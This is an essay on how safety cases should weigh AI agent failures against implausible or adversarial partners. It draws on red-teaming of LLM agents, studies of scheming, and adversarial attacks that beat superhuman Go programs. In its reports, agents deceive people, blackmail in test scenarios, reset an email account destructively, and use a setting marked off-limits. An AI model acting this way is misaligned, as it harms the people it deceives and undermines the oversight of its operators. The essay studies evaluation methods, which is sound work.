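Blanchet and colleagues also suggest treating the radius as insurance. A decision maker decides how much average performance to give up and gets as much protection as that allows. The fraud-proof agent's failure rate is 0.65 percentage points higher at the estimated shares, but it hardly rises when the market changes. A company that has already chosen its agent can work backwards from the highest failure rate it will accept. If that is 2%, the original agent is acceptable as long as d stays below 2.9%.

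None of this helps much with partners who choose the agent because of its weaknesses. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* regards sets of all nearby distributions as conservative and studies shifts that a few parameters describe. The company could do the same by varying only the share of fabricated authority and keeping the ordinary sellers' relative shares fixed. If fabricated authority rises from 0.49% to 5% and the share of routine sellers falls to match, the failure rate is 1.4%. If word spreads and it rises to 20%, the failure rate is 4.4%. The company can't tell from a log recorded before word spread which of the two rates to expect.

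## What a failure against an implausible partner shows in a safety claim

Before releasing an agent, a developer often has to argue that it is safe enough. Engineers call a structured version of that argument a *safety case*. It claims that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting, and supports the claim with evidence, including test results. People disagree most about results from partners the agent may never meet. Suppose the invented purchasing agent pays an invoice twice because a seller told it that the law requires this on Wednesdays. One reader of the test report concludes that the agent is unsafe, and another dismisses the failure. Both may be right, because they may be judging different safety claims.

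### Existence, frequency and absence

A safety case can make three kinds of claim about a failure:

- An *existence claim* is that the failure can happen. In the notation used so far, f(b) > 0 for some partner b.
- A *frequency claim* is about how often the failure happens in use. The average A(p) equals some number, or stays below it.
- An *absence claim* is that the failure does not happen under stated conditions. For every partner b in a stated set S, f(b) = 0.

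The double payment settles the existence claim if the run was valid, meaning that the grader read the outcome correctly and the agent could have avoided the failure. Here the agent could have avoided it by refusing to pay.

The same payment hardly changes the frequency claim. This agent's forecast failure rate is 0.528% without absurd sellers. Including them at their 0.01% share would raise it to only 0.538%, even if the agent failed with every one of them.

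Whether a failure against an implausible partner refutes a claim that the agent never does something depends on which partners the claim covers. If a purchasing agent makes a payment on forbidden terms because of something implausible a test seller said, that refutes "the agent never agrees to forbidden terms with any seller". It doesn't bear on "the agent never agrees to forbidden terms with our 40 contracted suppliers" unless one of the 40 might say such a thing.

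Tests alone can't establish a claim that a failure never happens, because 3,000 runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.1%. Developers need some other reason to believe the claim, such as ordinary code that blocks any payment above the limit, whatever the language model has agreed to. With such a block, the claim also holds for sellers that nobody has thought of.

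The frequency calculation assumes that a failure with one partner is no evidence about the others. If the agent paid because it never checks what sellers tell it, the evaluators should also doubt their results for sellers who fabricate authority. Raising the failure rate with those sellers from 20% to 40% would add 0.098 points to the forecast, about ten times the most that the absurd sellers could add by themselves. Most of the dispute over implausible partners is about whether this kind of inference is justified.

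### One counterexample and its conditions

In February 2026, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break six LLM agents. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues) describes the results in eleven case studies. The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to chat, email, files and a memory that lasts between conversations. Each agent could run commands without restriction on its own cloud computer.

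In one case, a researcher who was not the agent's owner asked it to keep a fictional password secret, and later to delete the email that contained it. The agent had no tool for deleting email. When she kept pressing, it offered to reset its whole email account, which it called the "nuclear" option. She approved twice. The agent reset the account and lost access to its mail, but did not properly check that the secret was gone.

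Shapira and colleagues argue that showing a system is robust takes extensive evidence, but one concrete counterexample is enough to show that it is vulnerable. They were not trying to estimate failure rates. Security testers work the same way, since a building's owner wants to know about a broken lock even if no burglar has tried the door.

The counterexamples hold for the agents as the researchers set them up. OpenClaw's security advice is that these agents are not meant for several users and that untrusted people should not be able to message them directly. Shapira and colleagues disclose that they did not follow this advice and gave the agents more freedom than the default settings do. Their results therefore refute the claim that such an agent is safe with any stranger who can message it. A developer can still claim that the agent is safe with one owner when set up as recommended, but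 has to explain what will keep strangers out.

Shapira and colleagues also report some failed attempts, but their case studies don't show how many attempts each success took. An agent that gives in to the first polite request is much worse than one that withstands most expert attacks over two weeks, and showing that an agent can fail doesn't distinguish between them.

### Contrived scenarios

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, made the opposing case a few months earlier. It reviews studies of "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend, and compares them to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers reported impressive signs, such as a chimp signing "water bird" on seeing a swan, but seldom counted how often such things would happen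 by chance. When the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded and counted everything his own chimp signed, he found that the trainers had been prompting the answers without realising it.

One of the examples Summerfield and colleagues use is a set of experiments on *agentic misalignment* that Anthropic published in 2025. A model working as an assistant for a fictional company learns from an email that an employee is having an affair, and can use this to stop the employee from blocking its goal. Some models blackmailed the employee. Summerfield and colleagues accept that this shows models can behave this way, but object that it is little evidence of how often models would do so in real use, because nobody knows whether the behaviour would occur in a less contrived scenario. They note that Anthropic acknowledged in its supplementary material that the story ruled out other ways to reach the goal and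 put the model under strong pressure.

They also suspect that the story makes an ordinary result look sinister. A model given conflicting instructions will sometimes follow one and sometimes the other. Nobody would worry if a model wavered after a researcher told it to recommend one dessert and also said that another was better. But when the conflict is between finishing a task and shutting down, the same wavering is treated as evidence that AI resists human control. The dessert version would be a useful control condition, because any difference in rates between the two versions would be due to the stakes.

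Some of the objections also apply to existence claims. In a well-known story, GPT-4 hired a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, and lied to him to get him to solve a test meant to keep out bots. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model, and that the full prompts are not public. When a tester contributes to a failure, one example is no longer enough to show what the agent can do by itself.

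Anthropic did not claim that its scenarios were common. Its account of the experiments, which *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints, states that the company knew of no such case in real use. Anthropic argued that models from every major developer it tested showed at least some willingness to cause harm, and that the variety of harmful acts and motives suggests many more that the experiments did not cover. On this view, the blackmail story is one sample from a large class of situations, and the plausibility of the whole class matters more than that of the story.

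A situation that is unlikely in any one session can also still arise across many. Suppose the blackmail story needs five unusual features, and each appears independently in one session out of ten. All five then occur together in one session out of 100,000, or 100 times in ten million sessions. Evaluators could make the estimate less speculative by removing the features one at a time. If the model still threatens people after three of the five are gone, the remaining two occur together in one session out of 100, and the failure is far more relevant to a forecast. If it stops as soon as one feature is missing, Summerfield and colleagues' doubts look justified.

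Tests that only describe a situation to a model provide even weaker evidence. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) contrasts two ways to present the same dilemma. In a questionnaire, the model is told that a newer version will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, then asked whether it would. An agent at work would have to piece this together from lunch plans, a cheerful email about the new version, a fire-safety policy and a folder of files. To copy itself, it would have to take a series of actions that nobody had listed for it.

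Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young conclude, for reasons they call preliminary, that a model's answers about what it would do are unlikely to represent what an agent built on that model would do. Their argument applies to bad answers as much as to good ones. If a model says it would believe a seller's absurd claim, that doesn't settle even whether a purchasing agent built on it would ever pay an invoice because of such a claim.

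### Strange deployments

Researchers who defend odd tests can also reply that real use is odd. Some programmers run a coding agent in a loop that repeats the same instructions until the task is done. They may leave it unattended overnight and tell it to keep going until every test passes. This resembles the pressure that critics find artificial in safety tests. Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.6, during ordinary internal coding work, used a setting whose name warned that anyone who used it for another purpose would be fired.

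Faulty set-ups are common too. When Shapira and colleagues told an agent to check its email and reply when appropriate, it answered the same messages repeatedly because nobody had told it when to stop. Anyone receiving those replies would have been dealing with a very strange partner, though no one had designed it that way.

Models can also mistake real use for fiction. When the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told Gemini 3 that it was 2025, the model disputed this and accused him of faking his evidence. If a model sometimes treats a real customer's request as fiction, its misbehaviour in a test is harder to dismiss on the grounds that it took the test for fiction.

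These examples are evidence that an agent is more likely to meet something unusual, but they don't show what it will be. Suppose 2% of sessions are strange, each in one of 1,000 equally common ways. Each kind then makes up 0.002% of sessions, and a strange partner that evaluators invent may not match any of them. The argument is therefore a better reason to collect strange cases from real use than to invent them. It also supports repeating tests with sloppy instructions and broken tools, since these occur in deployment even when the partner is ordinary.

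### Testing the weakness

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* offers a way around the argument over scenarios. It describes several problems with tests in which language models play classic games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. The games are too simple to resemble real situations, and they probably appear in the models' training data. Small changes in wording alter the results. Models may recognise that they are being tested. A model that is bad at pursuing its own interests may also cooperate out of incompetence, in which case a more competent model may not cooperate.

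The proposal would break behaviour down into properties, meaning capabilities and tendencies that researchers can test separately. The foundation lists more than two dozen, including how well an agent judges whether others are trustworthy, what it assumes about strangers, whether it keeps commitments when doing so leaves it worse off, and how easily others can exploit it. Some studies would measure how a property affects what happens when agents interact, and others would measure how much of the property a given agent has. Because researchers can test each property in many different situations, no single scenario has to be realistic.

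For the purchasing agent, the relevant property might be whether it checks a claim before acting on it. Evaluators could test this with a false finance director, a false courier, an invented law and Huang and colleagues' whimsical buyers. If agents that fail with absurd claims also tend to fail with believable ones, testing with absurd partners is an easy way to detect a weakness that matters in ordinary trade. If the two kinds of failure are unrelated, evaluators learn only how the agent handles absurd partners. The close match between the WildChat and Petri rankings suggests that some tendencies carry over from ordinary to extreme situations, but it doesn't show which ones.

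This approach does not remove the need to choose partners. The Cooperative AI Foundation notes that an agent may show a property in one group and not in another, so any score for the property is still an average over some pool. It also acknowledges that the results may depend on how researchers define each property, and that leaving one out could undermine the whole analysis. It would therefore keep full scenarios as a check. Evaluators would use the properties to predict how an agent will do with a new partner, then run the test. An unpredicted failure with an implausible partner would show that the list of properties is incomplete.

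### A trick that Go players dismissed

All of these positions assume that evaluators can judge a partner's plausibility in advance. The board game Go offers an unusually well-documented case of such a judgement becoming outdated. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, capture each other's stones by surrounding them, and win by controlling more of the board. KataGo, a free program that learned mostly by playing against itself, is far stronger than any human when it searches ahead before each move. This search is measured in *visits*, roughly the number of positions the program examines per move.

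Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. Their first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, when it is about as strong as a top-100 European player. Training the attacker took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. But the attacker was a terrible player. Tony Wang, the first author, beat it twice by more than 250 points on a 361-point board, according to *Human games*, a page of the researchers' game records.

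The attacker won because of how the game was scored. It took one corner and scattered hopeless stones around the rest of the board. KataGo was far ahead and passed. The attacker passed too, which ended the game. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, which many Go programs use because they let a computer score games automatically, uncaptured stones count as alive, so KataGo got no points for the territory around them. Human players would agree that the stones were dead and remove them.

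Many Go players thought the result meant nothing. In *Potential rank inflation on OGS* (2022), a discussion on an online Go server, one player argued that the researchers had beaten the ruleset rather than the program. Even the researchers conceded on their website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, that KataGo was in a way right to rate its position as winning.

In the LessWrong discussion *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, one of the researchers answered the objection that the scoring was to blame for KataGo's losses. The researcher explained that KataGo had trained under several sets of rules, receives the current rules as an input, and would have lost these games under any of the similar rules it had trained with. With more search, KataGo detected the danger and stopped passing. A Go player who had raised the objection checked the rules and withdrew it.

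Another commenter then defended KataGo by pointing to how rarely the trick arose, rather than to the rules. The commenter said KataGo's developer was untroubled because the trick arose only in artificial situations and a little search fixed it. The commenter compared it to a road covered with realistic dolls of children, with a few real children hiding among them. A tired driver might hit a child, but nobody would redesign driving lessons for such a road, because the extra caution would make people worse drivers everywhere else.

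The researchers had established that the failure existed under stated rules without search, and their critics were making a claim about how often it would occur in ordinary use. That claim was weaker than it looked, because partners who exploited early passing had already turned up in real use. In the same discussion of online rankings, a former moderator of the server recalled that a couple of years earlier a cheat had found a way to make a bot pass too early and had used it on several accounts, and that a second person had begun to copy it. The moderator gave no technical details, so the trick may have differed from the published one.

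### From a bad player to a human winner

Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result. The first attacker lost all 1,000 games against this version. They trained a new attacker, which led KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones and then captured the ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until just before the capture. The table gives the new attacker's results.

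| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best human players. With ten million visits, it needs more than an hour per move on a good home computer. In the last two rows, KataGo played without the restriction on passing, which had made little difference at 4,096 visits.

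Any of the plausibility scores described earlier would have rated this opponent poorly, because it loses to amateurs and its moves resemble no other player's. KataGo's developer had known for years that Go programs misjudge rings of stones. The forum discussion *Ars Technica article about go* quotes him suggesting that a program counts a group's escape routes by following the stones in every direction until it reaches the ends. A ring has no ends, so the program would count the same routes repeatedly. This shortcut works on more than 99.9% of the data from natural games, so training does little to correct it.

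Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the researchers, then studied the attacker's games and tried the strategy himself without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and he also won after giving the bot a head start of nine stones. A human professional with that head start would almost never lose to anyone. He also beat Leela Zero, another superhuman program, at 100,000 visits, though the attacking program had won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero. People outside the project have since used the strategy against several other leading programs.

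An evaluator who dismissed the attacker as implausible in 2022 would have been right about the games played until then. Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness since KataGo came out in 2019. The strategy's share of real games rose because it was easy to copy once found. Finding it took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo, but using it took only an expert and a set of game records. The attacker's results against Leela Zero also understated the danger, because a person who understood the strategy could adapt it to a new opponent.

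This is one case, and the researchers picked KataGo because they expected it to be hard to beat, not because it was typical. Go also has many skilled players who would enjoy beating a famous program. The case shows that an implausible partner can become plausible, but not how often people copy odd partners. People are most likely to copy a tactic when they can carry it out, lose little by trying it, and gain if it works. The buyer who cites an imaginary coffee treaty meets all three conditions, but the cook who sabotages anyone who misses a secret signal does not, because the cook loses too.

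### Defences that stop one attacker

Even after KataGo's developer learned of the ring strategy, the weakness was hard to remove. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- **Practice on examples.** KataGo's developer added positions with rings to a small fraction of its training games.
- **An arms race.** The researchers trained an attacker, trained KataGo against it, and repeated this for nine rounds.
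- **A different kind of network.** They built a new Go program on a vision transformer, in case the fault lay in the convolutional design of the earlier ones.

The first two defences worked well against the attackers that the programs had trained with, and KataGo no longer lost to the original attacker. But newly trained attackers beat all three defences. When the defending programs used 65,536 visits per move, the attackers won 56% of games against KataGo's May 2024 network, 42% against the program from the arms race and 78% against the transformer. Most of the reliable attacks were new versions of the ring strategy, and the differences hardly matter to a person defending against them. One attack was new and got KataGo to give away two stones for nothing, though it worked less well when KataGo searched more.

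The defences did make attacks harder. One new attacker won 81% of its games against the arms-race program at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found it easy to defend against any fixed attack, and think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. The newest network they tested dates from May 2024, and nobody seems to have published a test showing that a later one withstands newly trained attackers.

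Results like these are a reason to be careful when a developer reports that an agent no longer fails with an exotic partner. Passing a retest with the same partner supports only the claim that the agent no longer fails with that partner. To claim that the weakness is gone, the developer needs to search again for partners that make the repaired agent fail. The Go results also support testing properties. The weakness in judging rings outlasted every opponent that exploited it, so the first strange opponent was good evidence about later ones.

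### What a car must foresee

Makers of cars have had to decide for decades which unlikely situations count against them. UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that can keep their lane without the driver's help, requires that the system cause no collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". The phrase has no fixed probability attached to it, but for some situations the regulation sets an exact limit. If another car cuts in, and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the system must avoid hitting it whenever

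TTC > v / (2 × 6) + 0.35.

TTC is the time in seconds until the cars would collide at their current speeds, v is the difference between the speeds in metres per second, 6 is the braking rate in metres per second squared, and 0.35 is a delay in seconds. If the car is closing at 10 metres per second, it must avoid a collision after any cut-in that leaves it about 1.2 seconds or more. A collision after a cut-in that leaves less time doesn't automatically count as the system's failure. The regulation's guidance uses a competent and careful human driver as the standard for what is preventable.

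Tseng and colleagues use a similar standard for Go. By one of their definitions, a program is robust if nobody can make it commit a losing blunder that a human would not commit. A plausibility score would give absurd partners little weight, but under this standard failures against them are serious. A careful human buyer might be fooled by someone posing as the finance director, but would never believe in a law about paying twice on Wednesdays. The more absurd the claim, the easier the failure was to prevent and the harder it is to excuse, however rarely anyone will make such a claim.

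ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in a car's electronics, takes frequency into account. Engineers rate each hazard on severity (how badly people could be hurt, S0 to S3), exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters, E0 to E4) and controllability (how likely the driver or others are to avoid the harm, C0 to C3). If none of the ratings is zero, the required level can be found by adding them. A total of 10 requires the strictest development process, level D, and totals of 9, 8 and 7 require levels C, B and A. Lower totals require only ordinary quality management.

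A potentially fatal fault that drivers can't control therefore gets level D if the situation arises on almost every drive (3 + 4 + 3), and still gets level A, which has lighter requirements, if it arises less than once a year for most drivers (3 + 1 + 3). Engineers can also assign E0 to a situation they consider too unlikely to pursue, but they have to record why.

A purchasing agent would need different scales, because ISO 26262 is about injuries and not money. The exposure rating would also depend on whether it is counted per purchase or per year. Absurd sellers appear in one purchase out of 10,000, which sounds very low, but a company that makes a million purchases a year meets 100 of them. Controllability would usually be poor, since nobody is watching while the agent trades.

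ISO 21448 covers dangers that arise when nothing breaks but the design isn't good enough for the situation, as when low sun blinds a camera. It includes misuse that the maker can reasonably foresee, such as a driver who trusts the system too much and stops watching the road. Engineers sort scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known, and they have to look for hazardous ones that nobody has identified, much as an evaluator does by generating exotic partners.

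### Partners who choose what to do

The comparison with driving works best for partners who aren't trying to exploit the agent. Drivers don't cut in more often on a car that handles cut-ins badly, so engineers can measure exposure once and use it for every design. The traffic tests by Feng and colleagues also depend on the natural frequency of each manoeuvre staying the same whichever car is tested. A fraudster looks for the tactic that works, so an exposure rating would depend on the agent's weaknesses.

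The car industry assesses attackers separately. ISO 21448 excludes cyberattacks, which are covered by another standard, ISO/SAE 21434. Under that standard, engineers can rate how feasible an attack is by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, opportunity and equipment it takes, without having to guess how many people will try it.

Evaluators could rate hostile test partners in the same way. Finding the Go attack took a lot of computing, but repeating it took only an expert player and some game records. An absurd claim to a purchasing agent takes one message and no expertise, so it would get the highest feasibility rating, even though its share in the logs is 0.01%. A seller who needs to read the agent's private instructions would rate lower, as long as those instructions stay private. Feasibility helps identify which of the guessed shares could rise quickly, so the evaluator can vary those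 shares most. It can't replace p(b) in a forecast, because it isn't a frequency.

### Writing the claim down

A safety claim based on tests with other agents or people should state which partners it covers, how the evaluators weighted them and where the weights came from. It should also list the failures that the evaluators saw and left out, with a reason for each. For the invented purchasing agent, the first part might read:

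*We tested five types of seller, 200 runs each, all through the marketplace's own message system. At the shares in our log of 200,000 purchases, we expect failures in 0.53% of purchases. If 1% of purchases moved to the worst type we tested, we would expect 1.03%. The worst type makes absurd claims. It accounts for 0.01% of the purchases in our log, and the agent failed in half of its test runs with it.*

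This keeps the absurd sellers in the claim at their estimated weight. The reader can see both the 50% and the 0.01% and dispute either. A table works better for failures that the evaluators leave out. The cases below are also invented.

| Failure left out | Result | Reason | What would bring it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller alters the order after signing | 200 of 200 | No agent could have prevented it | The agent gains a way to check the final order |
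| Seller sends instructions by email | 30 of 100 | The agent can't receive email | The company connects an email account |
| Seller has read the agent's private instructions | 12 of 20 | The instructions are secret | A leak |
| Five sellers collude and pose as rivals | 9 of 50 | None found in 200,000 purchases | A first case, or a published method |

Some of the reasons are stronger than others. Unavoidable failures belong in a description of the market's risks, but they don't count against the agent. The email exclusion is based on a fact about the software that outsiders can check. The secrecy of the instructions is only an assumption, and the collusion exclusion is based on rarity alone. Even with no cases in the log, collusion could affect up to about 15 purchases a year for a company that makes a million, and the evaluators would only know about it if they had a way to detect it. The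 last column matters most for such cases, because that is where the company commits to looking again.

Publishing a failure can make the partner that causes it more common, as happened with the ring strategy. A developer can limit this by naming the type of partner and the failure rate without printing the exact script. The moderator of the Go server did something similar. After trying to alert the bots' owner and getting no reply, the moderator shut the bots down, and was still keeping the technical details private years later. Independent evaluators would still need the full script to check the result.

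Some published work already contains parts of such a statement. Williams and colleagues list the ChatGPT traffic they left out of their forecasts, and calculate how rare a new misbehaviour would have to be for their audit to miss it. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports its forecasts separately from its tests with messages from outside agents. Shapira and colleagues say which security advice they ignored. These disclosures describe how researchers ran a test. If evaluators also listed the failures they saw and decided not to count, outsiders could challenge the judgement that a partner is too implausible to matter.
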